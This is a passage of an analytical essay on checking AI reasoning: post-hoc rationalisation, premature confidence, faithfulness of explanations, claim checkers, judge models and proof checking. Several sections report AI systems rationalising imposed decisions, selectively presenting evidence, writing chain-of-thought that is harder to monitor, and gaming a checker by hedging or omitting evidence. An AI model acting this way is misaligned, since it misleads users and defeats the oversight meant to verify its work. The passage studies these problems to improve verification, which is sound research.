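*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of rationalisation, because the researchers caused some of the models' decisions. They studied models deciding whether to use a tool, and could sometimes read the decision from a model's internal activity before it had written a word. Altering that activity flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

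### Premature confidence

If a model settles on an answer early, its reasoning may also be worse. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested this in May 2026 with two 32-billion-parameter models. They cut each chain of thought at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer immediately, several times at each point. They then measured how often these answers matched its final one. If agreement rose steadily, the model's confidence was progressive. If agreement was already high at the start and stayed there, it was premature. (The dividing line was a rank correlation of 0.4 between agreement and position in the chain.)

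Another model, o3-mini, checked the reasoning for five categories of flaw:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Misreading | The reasoning misstates the question |
| Ignored evidence | It overlooks strong evidence for a different answer |
| Wrong conclusion | The final answer contradicts the reasoning before it |
| Unsupported conclusion | It makes a claim that nothing earlier supports |
| Internal contradiction | It contradicts one of its own earlier statements |

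Prematurely confident chains had more flaws on all four tests, but the difference was large only on commonsense questions:

| Test | Flaws per chain, premature | Flaws per chain, progressive |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law school admission test | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories | 1.14 | 1.05 |

On the law school test, ignored evidence was 4.5 times as common in the premature chains, and unsupported conclusions were 2.2 times as common. On other tests, some categories were less common in the premature chains. The two groups also contained different questions, so deciding early may not explain all of the difference.

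The flaw counts are doubtful too. Gai and colleagues illustrate the most common category, a wrong conclusion, with an answer that fits its reasoning. The question asks which idea a man called James might *not* like. The model wrote that James would probably favour option D and then chose A. They treat this as a contradiction, but if James would favour D, that is a reason not to choose it.

To fix this, they reward models in training for becoming confident gradually. At six points in each chain, they measure how often the model would give the correct answer, multiply the six results in order by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and add up the products. They subtract a multiple of this total from the training signal. If the model is always right from the start, the total is 0. If its success rate rises evenly from 0 to 1, the total is −0.7, so subtracting it gives the model a bonus.

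| Task and model | Correct answers, ordinary training → with remedy | Chains with a flaw, ordinary training → with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard number puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% → 61.1% | 93.5% → 45.5% |
| Easy number puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% → 81.4% | 29.0% → 23.0% |
| Science questions, Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% → 72.6% | 71.0% → 59.0% |

Part of the gain on hard puzzles came from rewarding models that reached the right answer midway but ended with a wrong one. When the researchers applied the remedy only to chains that ended correctly, accuracy still rose by 24 percentage points. The remedy improved faithfulness less. On competition mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model acknowledged misleading hints 22.2% of the time, up from 15.2%.

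### Whether the origin of the reasons matters

One position is that we can judge a justification without knowing where it came from. An appeal court compares a judge's written reasons with the law and the record, and doesn't ask how she actually reached her decision. A proof checker accepts a valid proof whoever wrote it. Bowers and Ludäscher's design rule for AI answers reflects this view.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) gives some support to this. It measured how strongly each step of a model's reasoning depended on earlier steps, and what share of that dependence was on steps that gave it no logical support. A high share means the model relied on something other than its apparent argument. Higher shares were associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but were only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

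The opposing view is that someone who has already decided will select evidence that suits the decision, so their case supports the conclusion less strongly than it appears to. Courts also partly accept this view, since they can set aside a well-reasoned judgment if the judge had a personal stake in the outcome.

The first position is right when the evidence is complete. In one of Gai and colleagues' number puzzles, the goal is to make 936 using 467, 55 and 524 once each. A model might guess the solution and invent an explanation of how it got there. But (467 + 524) − 55 is 936, and nothing the model left out could change that. The same can be true outside mathematics. If a model cites one clause of a contract, a checker who has the whole contract can look for an exception herself.

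The second position is right when the model chose which evidence to show. Suppose it has ten independent documents on the warehouse fire, and each points to a faulty charger with probability 0.6 if a charger caused the fire and 0.3 if it didn't. A document that points to a charger has a likelihood ratio of 2, and one that doesn't has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. The model shows three documents, all pointing to a charger.

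| How the reader came to see the documents | Likelihood ratio for a faulty charger |
|---|---|
| The model picked three at random | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| The model would show three favourable documents whenever it had at least three | 0.988/0.617 = 1.6 |
| The model disclosed all ten, and the other seven don't point to a charger | 8 × (4/7)⁷ = 0.16 |

In the second row, 0.988 and 0.617 are the probabilities that at least three of ten documents are favourable if the charger is faulty and if it is not. All three documents are genuine and each supports the conclusion, but together they are only slightly better than no evidence. If the other seven are unfavourable, the full set is evidence against the conclusion.

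The harm here comes from selecting the evidence, not from deciding first. The reader would be fully informed if the model blamed the charger immediately but then disclosed all ten documents, whereas she would be misled if it weighed all ten honestly but showed her only the best three. Disclosing the full record therefore helps her more than making the reasoning faithful. If she can't get the record, knowing how the model chose its evidence still tells her whether to use 8 or 1.6.

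### Accepting an answer and predicting the next one

A support check is enough to accept a particular conclusion when the checker has all the relevant evidence. It isn't enough to tell whether the model would treat another job applicant the same way, or whether it is pursuing a hidden aim. Both questions concern what the model will do in other cases, which depends on what caused its answer in this one.

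*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.2's stated reason supported its answer but did not predict its choice when the details changed. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight on, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the principle still favored going straight on, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

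They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them about health, work and money. Other models saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The models that wrote the explanations scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations helped. The average was 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas like the one about the car. Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions.

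An explanation from a different model that had given the same answer was nearly as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and other models' scored 31.7%, so most of the benefit didn't require special knowledge of what had caused the answer.

The strongest current models may be harder to predict. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model had more control over what it wrote there. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in its more powerful models. A user who needs to predict a model's behaviour can also test it directly by changing one detail of a case, such as who is in the car's path, and seeing whether the answer changes.

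## How far could such checking scale?

The warehouse answer has one conclusion and three cited documents, so one person could check it thoroughly. A research report written by a model may contain more than a hundred claims and cite fifty documents. Much of the checking work grows faster than the report's length.

### How the work grows

In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs a probability table with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and an eleventh parent would double that. An analyst can cut this to about ten numbers by assuming that each parent acts independently of the others, but then has to justify the assumption.

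To look for double counting, a checker has to compare sources with one another. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs among *k* sources, so 50 sources make 1,225 pairs. Fifty is a realistic number, since Gemini Deep Research's reports drew on an average of 49 documents in one of the datasets that Singha Roy and colleagues used. If the documents name their origins, the checker can instead trace each one back, which takes only 50 enquiries.

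Checking every claim against every document requires as many checks as the number of claims times the number of documents. SmoothScore makes three model calls for each pairing of a main conclusion with a document. On the largest dataset, Gemini's reports averaged about 7 main conclusions and 39 documents, which comes to roughly 800 calls per report.

The total is that low only because SmoothScore leaves out all the lesser claims. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compiled complete lists of the claims in 60 research papers, for a total of 7,300, or about 122 per paper. Checking 122 claims against 39 documents in the same way would take about 14,000 calls.

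### What checking costs

Model calls are cheap, but three recent systems show how much the price depends on the depth of the check. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models that decide whether a reference is genuine and accurate. FactReview checks a paper's claims against the paper itself, related literature and sometimes the authors' code. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepFact-Eval, a checker that searches the wider literature for each claim and reads about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the process.

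| Checker | Unit of work | Cost of model calls | Human effort on similar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in *HALLMARK* | One reference | About half a cent (2.4 seconds) | Not measured |
| FactReview | One paper, about 122 claims | $3.20 | 96 minutes for an unaided review |
| DeepFact-Eval | One claim | $1.16 | About 25 minutes |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | One claim | $0.21 | About 25 minutes |

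Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours, including several rounds of review, to label 944 claims, an average of about 25 minutes each. DeepFact-Eval costs less than $3 for each hour of expert time. It judged 83.4% of claims correctly when it checked them one at a time, and 76.3% when it checked them in groups of ten.

Checking a report can still cost far more than writing it. According to *DRBench Pro* (2026), the model calls for one research report cost between about one cent and $2.13. The 944 claims came from 20 reports, about 47 per report, so checking them individually would cost about $55 per report.

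Yue and colleagues also measured how a checker's report affects a human reviewer's work. Graduate students who reviewed papers alone took 95.6 minutes and found 5.6 of the known problems per paper. With FactReview's report, they took 24.8 minutes and found 9.4. These times exclude FactReview's running time, which could be up to an hour. The comparison may also favour FactReview, because the annotators who listed the known problems started from claims that part of the system had extracted.

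### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model converts an answer into a chart with 200 links and gets each link right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole chart is right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The model would have to get each link right 99.95% of the time to have a 90% chance of producing a perfect chart. The 99% rate is hypothetical and generous. GPT-4o got about 30% of its links wrong when it linked the steps of competition mathematics solutions.

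Real errors probably cluster, because a model that misreads one document may draw several bad links from it. For the same average error rate, clustering makes an error-free chart more likely, but a chart with any errors will tend to have several related ones.

Most users don't need a perfect chart. At 99% accuracy, the chart has two wrong links on average, and they may not matter. If the conclusion depends on only ten of the links, there is about a 90% chance that all ten are correct.

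### Why most flags may be false alarms

A checker also makes mistakes. Suppose, again with invented rates, that 5% of the 200 links are faulty, and that the checker flags 80% of the faulty links and 10% of the sound ones. It catches 8 of the 10 faults but raises 19 false alarms, so only 8 of its 27 flags are right. The links that pass are still more reliable than the full set, since only 2 of those 173 are faulty.

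Kim and colleagues measured such rates for references. Applied to 200 references, 10 of them bad, their rates give these averages:

| Checker | Bad references found | False alarms | Flags in total | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rates | 8.0 | 19.0 | 27.0 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 | 29.3 | 38.3 | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.4 | 78.1 | 86.5 | 10% |
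| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.1 | 133.4 | 142.5 | 6% |

Checking whether a reference is accurate is easier than checking whether a source supports a claim. DeepFact-Eval's published scores imply that it wrongly flags 12% of sound claims and catches about three-quarters of faulty ones, which is close to the invented rates. If 10 of 200 claims were faulty, it would raise about 30 flags, and about a quarter of them would be correct.

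But faults were much more common than that in the reports Huang and colleagues studied. Excluding errors the researchers had planted, 27% of the test claims were unsupported, partly because they had selected important and risky claims. At that rate, DeepFact-Eval would raise about 58 flags on 200 claims, and 70% would be right. The checker is therefore much more useful on careless work, and as models make fewer mistakes, a larger share of its flags will be false unless it improves too.

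At 25 minutes each, the 22 or so false alarms in the 5% case would take up about nine hours of an expert's time. Reviewing a flag can be quicker than checking from scratch, because each flag comes with an explanation. In the first round of reviewing such flags, Huang and colleagues' experts spent about half as long per claim as they had when working alone.

A checker's measured rates can also change. Between May and September 2026, the share of genuine references that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, although Kim and colleagues requested the same model both times. Rewording the prompt moved models' false-alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. Checkers that people depend on therefore need repeated testing on examples with known faults.

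Combining several checks doesn't necessarily help. Kim and colleagues looked up each reference in three databases. Flagging a reference when any database lacked it caught 84% of the bad references but wrongly flagged 73% of the good ones. Flagging it only when all three lacked it wrongly flagged 5% of the good references but caught 25% of the bad ones.

### How reliable judge models are

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (August 2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues asked whether judge models could replace people in assessing legal reasoning. GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three judge models then scored how thoroughly it handled each of four legal steps, using the Court's own reasoning for comparison.

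On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the judge models was 0.41 and agreement among the students was 0.09. Each judge's scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people. The judges' consistency was limited, since they barely agreed on how concise the answers were.

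The students' agreement of 0.09 is low partly because most of their scores were near the top of the scale. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Scores that vary so little limit how well any judge could match them. By the usual formula, the average of three raters who agree at 0.09 has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 is better than it looks. The study is a good reason to distrust fine distinctions in a judge model's scores, but it doesn't show that the students' scores were more accurate.

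Judge models may do better when they only have to choose between two answers. For *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three people with legal training compared pairs of answers to 500 legal questions for helpfulness and factual correctness. The researchers found support for using a model as the judge for that task. But the better answer may still contain an unsupported step.

### Shared blind spots

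A model that checks its own answer may miss the same faults it missed while writing it. Using models from different companies doesn't remove this risk. Raina and colleagues used judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, yet all were more generous than the students about the hardest legal step, which is weighing a restriction on speech against the need for it.

Huang and colleagues' experiment shows why shared mistakes matter. Experts judged claims whose correct answers the researchers knew, then saw a model's verdict and reasons. When the expert was wrong and the model was right, the expert switched to the correct answer about 80% of the time. When both were wrong, which happened on 11% of the claims, no expert found the correct answer.

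A checker that uses the same model as the author can still help if it finds different evidence. Two of the systems in that study used GPT-4.1 but searched differently. When either one reviewed the other's verdicts, the resulting verdicts were more accurate than the originals.

Experts revised the benchmark's answer key after reading objections from versions of DeepFact-Eval. The key may therefore lean towards that system's way of judging claims, including its mistakes, and the system's score of 83.4% may be somewhat too high.

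### Training a model to satisfy the checker

A model could easily reduce the number of flags it gets from an evidence checker without supporting its conclusions any better. It could add plausible premises that a lenient judge will accept, hedge every conclusion, or leave out the power log. Developers can look for this by keeping some checks out of training. If a model passes the checks it trained on more and more often but does no better on the others, it has probably learned to satisfy the checker.

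Training a model to imitate examples of checked reasoning is milder than rewarding it for passing the check. When Hu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on such examples, it answered more questions correctly, but its share of unverified steps rose from 38% to 46%.

### Why computer-checked proof scales better

In mathematics, a computer can check a whole proof, such as the one Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in Lean to show that 474,397,531 is prime. Nobody has to read such a proof line by line, however long it is, because Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Errors therefore can't accumulate unnoticed. It doesn't matter whether the author and the checker share blind spots, or whether someone trained the author to satisfy the kernel, because anything the kernel accepts is a proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches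 the conjecture they meant to prove, but that statement is a tiny part of the text.

No such program can settle whether an evidential link holds. The warehouse case depends on how often fires at charging benches start in a charger, and whether the maintenance note refers to the clock that was in use. These are facts about the world, and fixed rules of inference can't supply them. Hu and colleagues' system, LogicTrack, uses a solver, but the solver's result is only as reliable as the model that translates each step and judges the assumptions.

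A simple program can apply agreed rules more consistently than a model. In FactReview, a model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient and which side it favours, and a program then uses fixed rules to assign the verdict. When Yue and colleagues gave a model the same evidence, judgements and rules and let it assign the verdicts instead, the share of faulty or doubtful claims marked as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

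### Checking part of the evidence

A checker can save work by checking only the decisive links, which it can find by removing each link in turn and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. In the warehouse case, removing the news article changes nothing, but the conclusion no longer follows without the step from the bench to the charger. Yue and colleagues do something similar when they run expensive experiments, starting with the claims on which a paper's main contribution depends. Removing links can't reveal evidence that is missing from the chart, so the checker should reserve some time to search for it.

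Random sampling is better for measuring how often a system makes mistakes. If 10 of 200 links are faulty, a checker who examines 50 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. If only one link is faulty but the conclusion depends on it, her chance of finding it is 25%. Sampling therefore suits a company monitoring thousands of answers more than a person relying on one. It is also harder for a model to exploit, because the model can't predict which links someone will check.

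Sampling can also reduce the work of resolving disputes. Huang and colleagues had experts review every case in which a model disagreed with the current answer key, and after three rounds the key was right on 90.9% of the claims with known answers. They calculated that this figure would have been 89.5% if the experts had reviewed a random three-quarters of the disputes, and 85.3% if they had reviewed a random half.

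A third approach, used by LogicTrack, is to require the model to give structured evidence, so that nobody has to extract it from prose. But a model may ignore the required structure. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5 7B gave answers without any steps, so LogicTrack had nothing to check.

Structure also lets programs that need little computing power do the routine checks. References have separate fields for title, authors and venue, and Kim and colleagues' database program settled 882 of 1,119 references without a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then examined the other 237. Together, the program and the model caught 99% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the good ones. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit on performance because they developed the program alongside the test.

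These approaches work well together. For an answer with 200 links, a program could check the quotations and arithmetic while an expert examined the ten most decisive links and 20 others chosen at random. At 25 minutes per link, the expert would need about 12 hours, compared with 83 for all 200. A hospital might pay for that before adopting a treatment guideline, but few people would to find out why a machine failed.
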